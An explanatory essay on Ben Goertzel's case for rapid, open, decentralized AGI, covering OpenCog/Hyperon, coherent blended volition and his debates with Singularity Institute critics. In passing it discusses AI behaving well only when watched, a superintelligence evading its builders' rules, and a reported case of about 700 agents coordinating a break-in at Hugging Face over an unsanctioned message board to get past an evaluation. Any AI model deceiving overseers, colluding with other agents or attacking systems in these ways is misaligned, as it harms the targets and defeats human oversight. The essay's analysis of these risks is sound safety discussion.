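# Ben Goertzel's Case for Reaching a Positive Singularity Through Rapid, Open AGI Development

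## What did Goertzel propose, and how has his ten-year claim fared?

Ben Goertzel is an American researcher who has worked in AI since the late 1980s. He co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project begun in 2008 that combines several kinds of learning and reasoning around a shared store of knowledge. A biography in IEET's *Consciousness and Thinking Machines* (2012) describes him as the main person behind the conference series on artificial general intelligence. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, he popularised that term in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

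Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, or wider. The Singularity is a period in which AI beyond human level changes the world faster than people can predict or follow. Goertzel calls a Singularity positive if it goes well for humans and other sentient beings. His best-known forecast is that people could reach a positive Singularity in about ten years with a serious, well-funded attempt.

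Goertzel first made the claim in a talk at TransVision, an annual transhumanist conference. He wrote it up in 2010 as an essay, which became the title essay of his 2014 collection, *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. The essay gives both 2006 and 2007 as the year of the talk, but 2006 is correct. The archived site of TransVision06 (2006) lists Goertzel on its *Speakers* page and places the conference in Helsinki on 17–19 August 2006. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a correspondent for The New Atlantis (2009) heard him date the talk to 2006 and remark that he had seven years left.

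Some of the book's essays also discuss how to build and teach a thinking machine, and how open-source developers might make one more likely to be benevolent. Goertzel attacks the view that AGI without a safety proof would very probably end humanity, and asks whether the world needs an "AI nanny" to hold back dangerous technology for a while. He also discusses older transhumanist interests such as life extension and mind uploading.

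### The argument for ten years

Goertzel's ten-year claim is about how soon people could reach the Singularity if they set out to. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the Singularity, put it at 2045 by extending long-run trends in computing and other technologies, which assumes that people continue with whatever effort they are already making.

In a talk printed in a journal of the transhumanist Terasem movement, Goertzel (2007) said that powerful AGI was quite possible by 2020, given a concerted effort at funding. He acknowledged that the date was imprecise, remarking that 2020 "has a nice ring to it". He also said that his own system, Novamente, might get there in five years with enough money and if everything went right.

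Goertzel argues that effort matters so much partly because people who think a goal is decades away tend not to attempt it. He tells the story of George Dantzig, who arrived late to a statistics lecture as a graduate student at Berkeley in 1939, copied two open problems from the blackboard, and solved them thinking they were homework. The story illustrates how discouragement works, but Dantzig's problems happened to have solutions within his reach, and we don't hear about students who mistake intractable problems for homework. Even if pessimism had held AGI research back, that would be no reason to think AGI was ten years away in 2006.

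Goertzel's other example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built a working atomic bomb about three years after deciding to. Here too the starting point matters, because physicists had already split uranium and knew in outline what a bomb had to do. AGI researchers in 2006 had no comparable theory and disagreed about what kind of system to build. The example is also slightly at odds with Goertzel's preference for many small teams over one giant programme, although the bomb's builders did try several ways of producing fissile material at once because they could not tell which would work.

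If nobody knows which AGI design will succeed, a funder does better to back several than to commit everything to one. Goertzel also thought this plan would be cheap. In 2010 he estimated that a team of 33 people would cost about $5 million a year, and he was willing to bet that five years of this work, or $25 million, would produce an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the understanding of a small child. At that rate, a hundred such teams would have cost $2.5 billion.

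Goertzel thought AI was the technology to back because it needs the least physical experimentation. Researchers in nanotechnology or biotechnology have to wait on laboratories, instruments and living tissue, whereas a programmer can change software and run it again the same day. For similar reasons, he preferred designing AI through computer science to copying the brain. He considered brain emulation more likely to succeed, since the brain already works, but he expected it to take until about 2040 because the neuroscience was missing. A computer science design might fail outright, but it might also arrive much sooner.

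Goertzel's claim has held up in part. Researchers have advanced AI quickly, without waiting for neuroscience. But the leading systems have needed enormous computing infrastructure, far beyond 33 people and some good hardware. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

### What other AGI researchers expected

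In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, that year's AGI conference, in Washington. This gave Ben Goertzel an early chance to compare his optimism with that of his colleagues. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven participants were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked at research organisations or technology companies, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research. The researchers asked participants when AI would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for a person), match a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science and exceed human intelligence. They also asked how $100 billion a year in funding would change those dates.

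The median respondent gave a machine a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. A hypothetical $100 billion in funding changed the answers by only a few years, though this result is less clear because a typing error led some participants to read the amount as $1 billion. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Several expected vast sums to slow the work because scholars would turn to administration and seeking funding.

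The respondents were closer to Goertzel on how to spend the money. Several recommended modest grants to a variety of groups, and some cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded national effort of the 1980s built around a single paradigm, as a warning. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), also reports that a majority favoured designs that integrate several techniques over any one technique. The survey therefore gives some support to his many-teams proposal, but hardly any to the idea that money could compress decades into ten years. The sample is small, and AI Impacts warns that people who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic about timing than most. That bias would make the survey's dates too early, so correcting for it would not help Goertzel's claim.

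The survey also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a commercial company. Four respondents put the chance above 60% regardless of who built it, and the full group did not agree on which builder would be safest.

### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog is an integrative design of the kind those respondents favoured. Its core is a network called the AtomSpace, whose nodes represent things and ideas and whose links represent the relations between them. Several very different programs read from and write to this network. A logic engine draws conclusions from uncertain statements, giving each a probability and a measure of the evidence behind it. An evolutionary learner generates variants of small programs and keeps those that do a job best. Neural networks find patterns in raw data such as images.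 An attention component directs the system's limited computing time to the parts of the network that matter at that moment. The system chooses actions by estimating how well each would serve its explicit goals.

Suppose such a system controls a virtual dog that has to learn to fetch. Its vision component adds the ball to the network. The logic engine infers from past rewards that bringing the ball back will probably please the owner. The evolutionary learner then searches for a sequence of movements that does so, while the logic engine rules out sequences that have no chance of working. Whatever works becomes new knowledge that every component can use. Goertzel calls this mutual help "cognitive synergy", and the design depends on it because each method gets stuck when it works alone. He has pursued the idea since the late 1990s. According to the writer Calum Chace's summary of a podcast interview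 with Goertzel, he says few others have done the same because the mathematics is complicated and the approach is hard to scale.

Hyperon, which UX Magazine's *Ben Goertzel on the Decentralization of AI* calls the successor to OpenCog, is meant to scale better. Its developers rebuilt the knowledge store to run across many machines and wrote a new programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs sit in the same network as the knowledge, so the system can examine and rewrite its own procedures. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), the paper that sets out the design, the team says it believes Hyperon is broad enough to reach human-level AGI and go further. The team also predicts that "simplistic cognitive architectures", among which it includes large language models and anything centred on them, will not achieve human-level AGI.

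The results are much more modest than the design. In early 2007 Novamente, the system from which OpenCog grew, controlled a somewhat awkward figure in a simulated world. Its teachers were working on games of fetch and on whether it remembered that a hidden object still existed. Goertzel had three people on the project full time and judged it perhaps 40% built. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, he showed a demonstration in the virtual world Second Life that dealt with ambiguity in language. The New Atlantis's correspondent was unimpressed and considered such ambiguity a beginner's problem that the field had been stuck on from the start. Late in 2010 Goertzel again estimated that the system was about 40% built, this time based on a revised design, and added that 40% of a brain does not have 40% of a brain's abilities.

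Little has been measured since then, and no published score places OpenCog or Hyperon near the leading language models on a general test. Goertzel told Info-Tech Research Group that he dislikes benchmarks and gives them little weight. Without such measurements, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the design was sound but underfunded or would have failed even with more money.

### Scoring the forecast

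The ten-year period ended in August 2016 if counted from the talk, and in 2020 if counted from the essay. The 2007 text also used the 2020 date. Neither AGI nor a Singularity had arrived by 2020. According to Chace, Goertzel replies that humanity never really tried. He notes that the US government found trillions of dollars for the economy after the 2008 banking crisis, and thinks it could find similar sums for AGI.

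He is right about the years in question. Nobody funded AGI on that scale before 2020, and nobody backed dozens of rival designs. Goertzel himself was not working on OpenCog full time. According to IEET's biography, in 2012 he was concentrating on his job as chief scientist of a financial prediction firm in Hong Kong. The missed dates therefore do not refute his forecast, but almost nothing could have. It holds "if we really, really try", so it stands as long as he can call the effort inadequate, and his own idea of an adequate effort has ranged from $25 million for one team to something on the scale of a bank rescue.

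The large sums came later and went mostly to a handful of companies that keep their best models closed and train ever larger neural networks, an approach the 2010 essay had dismissed as a route to human-level AI. Goertzel was right, contrary to most of the AGI-09 respondents, that heavy spending could bring the dates forward a long way, but he underestimated how far neural networks would go. His own alternative remains untested because Hyperon has never had comparable resources.

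In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release of GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. A few days later, the AGI Society, which is linked to the AGI conference and its journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society is not a detached observer, because Goertzel has a part in that conference series, but its assessment is careful. It points out that neither man had offered a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test.

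The society then set Astra's results against the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Some of the scores are very high:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
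| AutomationBench | Automating work tasks | 41.4% |

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society treats this as evidence about OpenAI's research as a whole rather than about Astra's generality, because abilities spread over several systems do not make any one of them general. It adds that nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

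ARC Prize, the group behind ARC-AGI-3, said publicly that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age that the test covers only a specific part of human intelligence. If AGI means learning and reasoning about as broadly as a person, Astra meets a large part of that definition, but there are no agreed tests yet for deciding whether it meets enough of it.

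Goertzel had given his own dates before Astra appeared. In January 2026, he called a breakthrough to human-level AGI that year "possible, not probable", with 2027 or 2028 as his best guess (Goertzel, 2026, *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*). He still doubted that scaling up language models would be enough, and named Hyperon among the alternatives. In a debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme on the dangers of AI, he predicted human-level AGI in 2029 and superintelligence within months of it. Kurzweil had long projected the same year for human-level AI from his trend lines.

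## How are an early start and open development meant to make AGI beneficial?

Goertzel also has to explain why AGI built early and in public would treat people well, since reaching the Singularity quickly would not make it positive. He gave his fullest answer in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), written with Joel Pitt, a colleague at his company Novamente. They borrow the term "Friendly AI" from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it for advanced AI that acts for human benefit and keeps doing so as it changes itself. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, and had discussed building an AGI whose Friendliness its designers could prove in advance.

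Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can prove an AGI will be Friendly. A proof would require new mathematics and a formal definition of Friendliness, and philosophers have struggled for centuries to formalise morality. It might also require a formal description of the physical world, for which physics has no complete theory. They therefore aim to make an AGI "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly, and they admit they cannot estimate how much their methods would help. They support the methods with arguments and design plans for OpenCog, but not with experimental results.

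### Teaching ethics and setting goals

Goertzel and Pitt want an AGI to have counterparts to all the mental abilities people use to make ethical judgments. Memory of past episodes would let it compare a new dilemma with an old one. Knowledge it can state in words would support reasoned judgment, and learned habits would help it do the right thing even when it could not say why. It should also be able to mirror people's feelings, notice when a situation raises an ethical question, and judge when an end justifies the means.

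The builders would then have to teach it, in an order suited to its development. For example, it would need to learn to share before lessons about justice could help it much. In the OpenCog plan, human players would teach AI-controlled characters in a game world by rewarding or reproaching them and explaining why. The characters would also watch how their teachers treated others, so teachers would have to follow their own rules. OpenCog would start with a tendency to seek its teacher's approval. This is a weakness, because the system could win approval by behaving well only when the teacher is watching. Goertzel and Pitt do not propose a test that would detect this.

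Goertzel and Pitt depart from the human model on goals. People drop goals, pursue conflicting ones, misjudge their own motives, and often abuse power when nobody oversees them. They think an AGI should instead have a few explicit "top goals", derive subgoals from them, and devote much of its activity to pursuing them. The builders would embed each top goal in a network of related concepts, so that removing the goal might leave much of its influence in place. Goertzel and Pitt concede that other processes in the system could still push it to act against its stated goals. Their own work on this was at an early stage. OpenCog's virtual characters had demands for energy, certainty and company, which the team had not chosen with Friendliness in mind.

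Stable goals matter most once an AGI begins recursive self-improvement, in which it improves its own design and so becomes better at making further improvements. Goertzel and Pitt want the early stages to go slowly, with the AGI consulting people and other AGIs about each change. They say this is almost the opposite of "boxing", the proposal to confine an AGI and limit its contact with the world. But consultation only works if the AGI is motivated to consult, so the builders must already have got its goals right. Consultation also puts a careful project at a disadvantage against a rival that lets its system rewrite itself alone.

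### Coherent blended volition

Someone still has to decide what the top goals should contain. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed leaving much of that decision to a program. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would look for wishes on which they converged. Goertzel responded on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben (2010), with "coherent aggregated volition", a compact and consistent set of values close to those humanity already has. The name suggested an average, which he had not intended, so he and Pitt switched to "coherent blended volition". This is a shared set of values that people reach by discussion, with enough of each side's view preserved to satisfy that side.

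Goertzel and Pitt illustrate extrapolation and aggregation with a man called Bob, who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply wishes to be non-violent. Extrapolation would discard his desire to kill because Bob aspires to be better. Aggregation would discard it because few people share it and it fits poorly with the rest of human values. Under blending, Bob would have to talk to people who disagree with him until they found something they could all accept.

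Goertzel and Pitt model such talks on a method described by Adam Kahane and Peter Senge, which helped opposing groups in South Africa end apartheid peacefully. Participants imagine possible futures together in great detail. This builds trust, draws them away from abstract positions, and sometimes leads them to ideas that neither side would have had alone. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that new internet tools could do the same for many more people. They also wanted to connect early AGIs closely to the "Global Brain", the combined network of people, computers and stored information, so that an AGI could learn ethics from many people at once.

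Blending has the advantage that people can see the result and reject it. A program that extrapolates their wishes would depend on many subtle choices by its designers, and Goertzel and Pitt see no strong reason to expect the extrapolated wishes to converge. But people may not reach agreement through discussion either, since one group may be unable to accept what another considers essential. A blend of current opinion can also preserve a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Wide consultation in a society that took slavery for granted might well have endorsed it, an error of the kind Yudkowsky's "if we knew more" was supposed to correct.

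Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, takes the idea further by treating ethics itself as negotiation. He would train AGIs in conflict resolution, so that they look for options both sides can accept, and have them treat others as those others wish to be treated. He also acknowledges a difficulty, citing the Athenians, who demanded that the weaker island of Melos surrender and offered no moral justification. A superhuman AGI could likewise have little need to bargain.

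Goertzel and Pitt recognised that the internet of 2012 mostly hindered their plan, because it favoured short messages, like-minded groups and personalised feeds. Time was also limited, since people would have to agree on a blend before anyone could build it into the first powerful AGIs.

### "Sooner, not later"

Goertzel and Pitt want ethical theory to develop alongside working systems, so that researchers can revise their ideas at each stage. They consider using an AI nanny to allow time for this, but their more practical suggestion is to start serious AGI development early. The same design will advance more slowly on today's computers and programming tools than on those available in ten years, so an early start leaves more time to study the work. If everyone waits, a group with little interest in ethics could later use much better tools to rush through it.

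This invented example, which is not from Goertzel and Pitt, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose AGI takes 64 units of work, and a team starting now does one unit a year at first. Better tools double this rate every two years, whether or not anyone has started, so a team that waits until year 10 begins at 32 units a year.

| | Start now | Start in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to AGI | 9.1 years | 1.5 years |
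| AGI arrives | Year 9.1 | Year 11.5 |
| Time spent on the second half of the work | 1.9 years | 0.7 years |

The early team has partial systems to study for far longer, as Goertzel and Pitt say, but AGI arrives 2.4 years sooner, leaving less time for preparation that doesn't require a system to study. Most of the extra study time comes while the systems are weak, since the early team needs 7.2 years to get halfway. If the important dangers appear only in the second half, starting early gives researchers a little over one extra year to study them. The argument is strongest if researchers can learn a lot about strong systems from weak ones.

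The illustration also assumes that the early team has no effect on how fast tools improve. Early work may speed up the whole field by producing better methods and attracting money and rivals, and this is especially likely if the project is open, because anyone can build on its results. If early work shortened the doubling time from two years to 18 months, AGI would arrive after 7.4 years, about four years sooner than with the late start, and the second half would take only 1.4 years. An early start also doesn't stop a careless group from using the better tools later, unless the early team has already finished or has learned something that protects people from that group.

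### Open and closed development

Open development means building AGI with public code and designs that anyone may inspect, use and change. The Singularity Institute helped found OpenCog, but by 2012 it preferred closed development. Goertzel and Pitt call their preference for openness intuitive and acknowledge arguments on both sides.

They expect public code to get more scrutiny than private code, in line with the programmers' saying that enough eyes make all bugs shallow. Outside theorists could also find flaws in the design. They distrust any self-appointed elite that claims to know what is best for everyone, however good its intentions. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because a closed group's leaders can be corrupted, a member can defect with the technology, and outsiders can seize its work by force.

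OpenAI's history lends some support to this distrust. In the company's early years, Goertzel noted on his website that it was starting with open-source development but had made no long-term commitment to it. It now keeps its best models closed. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel treats the company as proof that founders' promises do not survive pressure from investors, and concludes that any AGI infrastructure a single faction can capture will very probably be captured. OpenAI's change is good evidence that voluntary openness is fragile, but it does not show whether an AGI that stayed open would be Friendly.

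The main risk of openness, which Goertzel and Pitt concede, is that terrorists or other malicious groups could copy the project and turn it into something dangerous. They find some reassurance in how little use terrorists have made of dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because such groups rarely attract people who can turn it into working technology. This is less reassuring now because capable AI agents can do much of the engineering, so a group that obtains one needs fewer skilled people.

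Models with downloadable weights offer a partial test of open development. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own computers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) likens such models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. How far they trail the best closed models matters to the arguments both for and against openness. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, asserts that new abilities spread from the leading developer to everyone else within months. If he is right, openness helps keep powerful AI from belonging only to closed companies, but malicious groups can also get similar abilities within months.

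Little is known about the misuse of open models because nobody routinely sees what people do with a model on their own machines, whereas a company that runs a closed model can monitor its users and suspend their accounts. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe. Goertzel observes that anyone with a model's weights can train away the protective behaviour its developer gave it. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi says the systems that get closed models to refuse requests are not foolproof, but he compares the difference they make to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. He adds that a closed model has an identifiable developer whom a victim can hold liable.

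Goertzel does not think open weights are enough. In 2025 he welcomed the release of an open model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, writing in TechRadar's *DeepSeek and the coming AI Cambrian explosion* that beneficial AGI was far more likely to come from open collaboration than from national silos. But in an interview summarised in AI Inside's *Ben Goertzel*, he said that real openness also requires developers to share their training data and explain their infrastructure, so that others can reproduce or change the system. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) likewise calls for fully open-source models. The distinction matters for Goertzel and Pitt's argument about scrutiny, because a programmer can find a bug by reading source code, but nobody can check billions of weights that way. The success of open weights is therefore evidence that openness spreads AI widely, but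 hardly any evidence that public review makes it safe.

### AGIs that correct one another

Goertzel and Pitt also hope that AGIs will police each other, an idea they take from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In a society of AGIs with roughly equal power and similar ethics, the others could step in when one began to misbehave. This would be easier if they could read each other's thoughts, which favours designs like OpenCog that store much of their knowledge in explicit form. The OpenCog team planned a translation system called Psynese for this purpose, but had not built it by 2012.

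Goertzel and Pitt concede that this protection fails if one AGI undergoes a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence that happens too fast for people to intervene. If its ethics changed at the same time, the other AGIs would be powerless to stop it, although Goertzel and Pitt suggest that they might have time to respond if the rogue AGI had trouble taking over their resources.

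A community can also go wrong together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

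Contact between these agents helped a harmful plan spread, whereas Goertzel and Pitt would have hoped it would restrain them. The case does not directly test their proposal, because OpenAI had not authorised the message board or set it up for mutual oversight, and the agents were all trying to get past the same evaluation. But it shows that large numbers and good communication are not enough to make agents restrain one another. AGIs have to share enough ethics to agree on what needs correcting, yet differ enough that they don't all make the same mistake. Goertzel and Pitt stress the shared ethics and say little about how to secure the differences. The incident doesn't support closed development either, since the agents belonged to a closed developer.

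### SingularityNET, the ASI Alliance and ASI:Chain

A company that owned the machines an AGI ran on could control it even if its code were public. Goertzel therefore also wants decentralized development, building and running AGI on resources owned by many parties so that no single company or state controls it. He founded SingularityNET in 2017 to provide the infrastructure. In 2024 it joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, to form the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance.

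The partners merged their digital tokens but kept their organisations separate. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger for AGI/ASI*, Goertzel said that a common token would give the teams a reason to work together without putting anyone in charge of the rest. The combined tokens were then worth roughly $4.2 billion. BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) reports that Ocean Protocol's foundation soon withdrew during a dispute with Fetch.ai's chief executive.

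The Alliance's main project is ASI:Chain, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central owner). Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, would do the reasoning. ASI:Chain would connect Hyperon systems on different owners' machines and let AI agents pay one another for computing and memory. In DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel said that developers could verify what a program will do before it runs. Time locks would delay changes to the system, and token holders would have a say in how it is run.

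Most of this is still to come. The Alliance opened a trial network for developers in November 2025. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz reported that a public test network was due that year and the full network in late 2026 or early 2027. Some related services are further along. ASI:Cloud, which rents out computing power, had more than 1,000 users by late 2025, according to Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*. ASI:Create, a platform for building agents, began a closed trial in February 2026. ASI:Cloud mainly offers existing open models such as Llama and Qwen, so its user count is little evidence of whether a decentralized network can produce or govern an AGI.

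Token ownership could concentrate control again. Goertzel describes ASI:Chain's planned voting system, delegated proof of stake, as democratic. In such systems, token holders elect the operators who validate transactions, but votes are usually weighted by the number of tokens held, so a few rich holders can outvote thousands of small ones. Exchanges may also be able to vote with the tokens they store for customers. In 2020, several exchanges did this on Steem, another blockchain with delegated voting, and helped the new owner of the company behind it replace the elected operators. The risk for ASI:Chain will depend on how widely its tokens are held and how many holders vote.

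Computing power may be harder to distribute than votes. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI is moving into ever larger data centres, because adding computing power has been the way to make it more intelligent. Goertzel replies that Hyperon can run on networks of ordinary computers, partly because its preferred training method for neural networks lets each part learn from nearby signals. He has yet to demonstrate this with an AGI. In the AI Inside interview, he also acknowledged that some parts of an AGI might need central server farms, and estimated that even an open, decentralized effort would need hundreds of millions of dollars for hardware. If the strongest systems keep needing huge data centres, the owners of those centres will have most of the power, however widely the tokens are distributed.

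Copying also remains a problem, because anyone who can copy an open network can run a version without its safeguards. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a technique called "cryptographic laterality" to make a decentralized AGI network harder to copy. But this also weakens a protection for open-source communities, whose members can leave with a copy if someone takes over the original project.

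## Why does Goertzel reject the case for slowing down, and how do his critics reply?

Starting early and publishing the code look reckless to anyone who believes that AGI built without a safety proof will kill everyone. Goertzel had worked closely with people who believed this. He held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute while it was helping to fund OpenCog, although OpenCog was the only research he directed. He gave up the title after the institute decided OpenCog was outside its focus, but stayed on as an adviser.

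By 2010, some of the Singularity Institute's sympathisers were posting comments on Goertzel's blog saying they hoped OpenCog would fail. One compared building AGI without complete certainty about its safety to committing the Holocaust. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) used "Scary Idea" to mean the claim that building AGI without a proof of safety, or something close to one, will very probably end humanity. He agrees that AGI could wipe out humanity, and thinks that nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI could too, but he disputes how likely AGI is to do so.

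### The four premises

Goertzel could not find a full argument for the Scary Idea, so he pieced one together from what its supporters had said. In his post, as republished by IEET, the argument has four premises, and he thinks the conclusion follows if they are true.

| Premise | Goertzel's answer in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds is unlikely to be friendly to humans | Plausible, but great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings |
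| Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them | Human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, so they are probably fairly robust |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level | Possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has plainly matched a highly intelligent person, and progress to that point will be somewhat gradual |
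| A hard takeoff without proven safety will very probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist | Nobody knows, because it depends on features of the AGI that researchers have yet to identify |

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel debated the post in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. By then Goertzel had a shorter answer to the argument about random minds, which was that nobody plans to build one. OpenCog's developers would choose its goals, give it a roughly humanlike design and raise it among people. This is a fair reply, but the developers' choices only help if they reliably shape what the AI ends up pursuing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also deliberately designed.

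Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the reasoning. Goertzel also complained that when he pressed the institute's people, they retreated from "almost sure" to "better safe than sorry". He was right to object to the switch, but the weaker claim is enough to justify a good deal of caution, because humanity could rebuild if 99% of people died but could not recover from extinction. A 5% risk of losing everyone would be a strong reason to wait if waiting reduced it, and Goertzel's attack on near-certainty does not refute that argument.

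His answer about fragile values is weaker. A LessWrong reader of the dialogue explained the worry that during a hard takeoff, an AI will come to understand its own design and fix its goals for good. If those goals leave out something people care about, nobody can add it later, and the AI is unlikely to arrive at human values by itself. Goertzel's evidence is that human values have changed and survived. But this is weak evidence about one very powerful AI with fixed goals, because human values changed over centuries, among people with similar needs and limited power over one another.

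The worry depends on a fast takeoff, since people could correct mistakes during a slow one. Goertzel's forecasts of takeoff speed have moved closer to his critics'. He now expects the jump to superintelligence to take months, and says it might take only a week if the AGI weren't cautious about altering itself.

### Can a superintelligence have a stupid goal?

Muehlhauser's case relies on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and does not require minds to be random. He and Goertzel discussed a superintelligence that wants to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought a superintelligent mind would drift away from such a stupid goal. Muehlhauser asked why it would. A machine that picks actions by how well they serve its goal would expect fewer Mickey Mouse images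 if it changed the goal, so it has a reason to keep the goal.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser argued that a superhuman AGI would also look for ways around any rules its builders had added to restrain it, because the rules would get in the way of its goal. Goertzel instead proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in practice a mind's intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. He had already argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so real minds run partly on other processes, which can shift the minds' goals. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument that minds would shift away from stupid goals.

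Bostrom's example was a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. Goertzel thought such a goal would probably give way to something "less idiotic". A LessWrong reader pointed out that people devote years to pi, inventing algorithms and building supercomputers for it, though nobody gave them that goal. This is good evidence that an intelligent mind can stay interested in pi, but weaker evidence that it could care about nothing else, since those people also have friends and families.

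Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, reviewed Bostrom's book of the same name and accused him of moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. Physics allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, Goertzel wrote, but nobody worries about it. He wanted to know which combinations of goals and intelligence are likely. For example, Bostrom argued that a "wide range" of goals would lead an AI to protect itself and gather resources, and Goertzel replied that nobody knows whether this means 90% of likely AIs or 0.01%. The complaint is reasonable, but if nobody knows, Goertzel can't be confident that the figure is low either.

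In the same review, Goertzel tended to agree that an AGI free to modify itself would probably abandon the human-friendly goals it started with. He disagreed with Bostrom about whether this would kill everyone, partly because a very advanced AGI might go elsewhere and leave people alone.

In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's 2010 post, some of his sympathisers hoped that an AGI would do more than neglect humans. One argued that it would keep them as partners because long-term cooperation would benefit it more than a quick gain. Others cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with others. Critics replied that this principle applies only when trading takes little time and effort and neither side can turn the other into something more useful. They argued that a superintelligence might find people too slow to deal with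 and might get more from their atoms than from their work.

In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), Shapira returned to the orthogonality thesis. Goertzel called it "very dishonest and misleading" but agreed that it was probably true in principle. Both accepted that the important question is whether people will actually build an intelligent AI with terrible goals. Goertzel compares giving an AI good goals to raising a child to be kind. When Shapira asked how much of a child's compassion is inborn, Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is inborn and said that an AGI's designers would have to supply that capacity. He considers this no harder than other major engineering projects.

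He is now also more hopeful that good goals will last. He has a mathematical argument that an AGI that has the right design and starts out compassionate will probably stay that way as it improves itself. But he has tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI with nasty goals would become kind. He therefore agrees with much of what his critics say about values, because people have to get an AGI's values right before it becomes too powerful to correct.

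### Proof or experiment

Goertzel also doubts that anyone could produce the proof his critics want. He says that Friendliness and the physical world are hard to formalise, and that a proof would hold only under certain assumptions, based on theories that physicists may later revise. He also suspects that any highly intelligent mind efficient enough to run on real computers will be partly unpredictable.

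These are good reasons to doubt a complete guarantee, but a narrower one would still be useful. With GOLEM, Goertzel tried to design an AI that could rewrite itself many times and become superintelligent while keeping its original goals. In 2010 he thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had made public. But it would need so much computing power that he was unsure whether anyone could ever build it. He put his effort into OpenCog, which offers no such guarantee.

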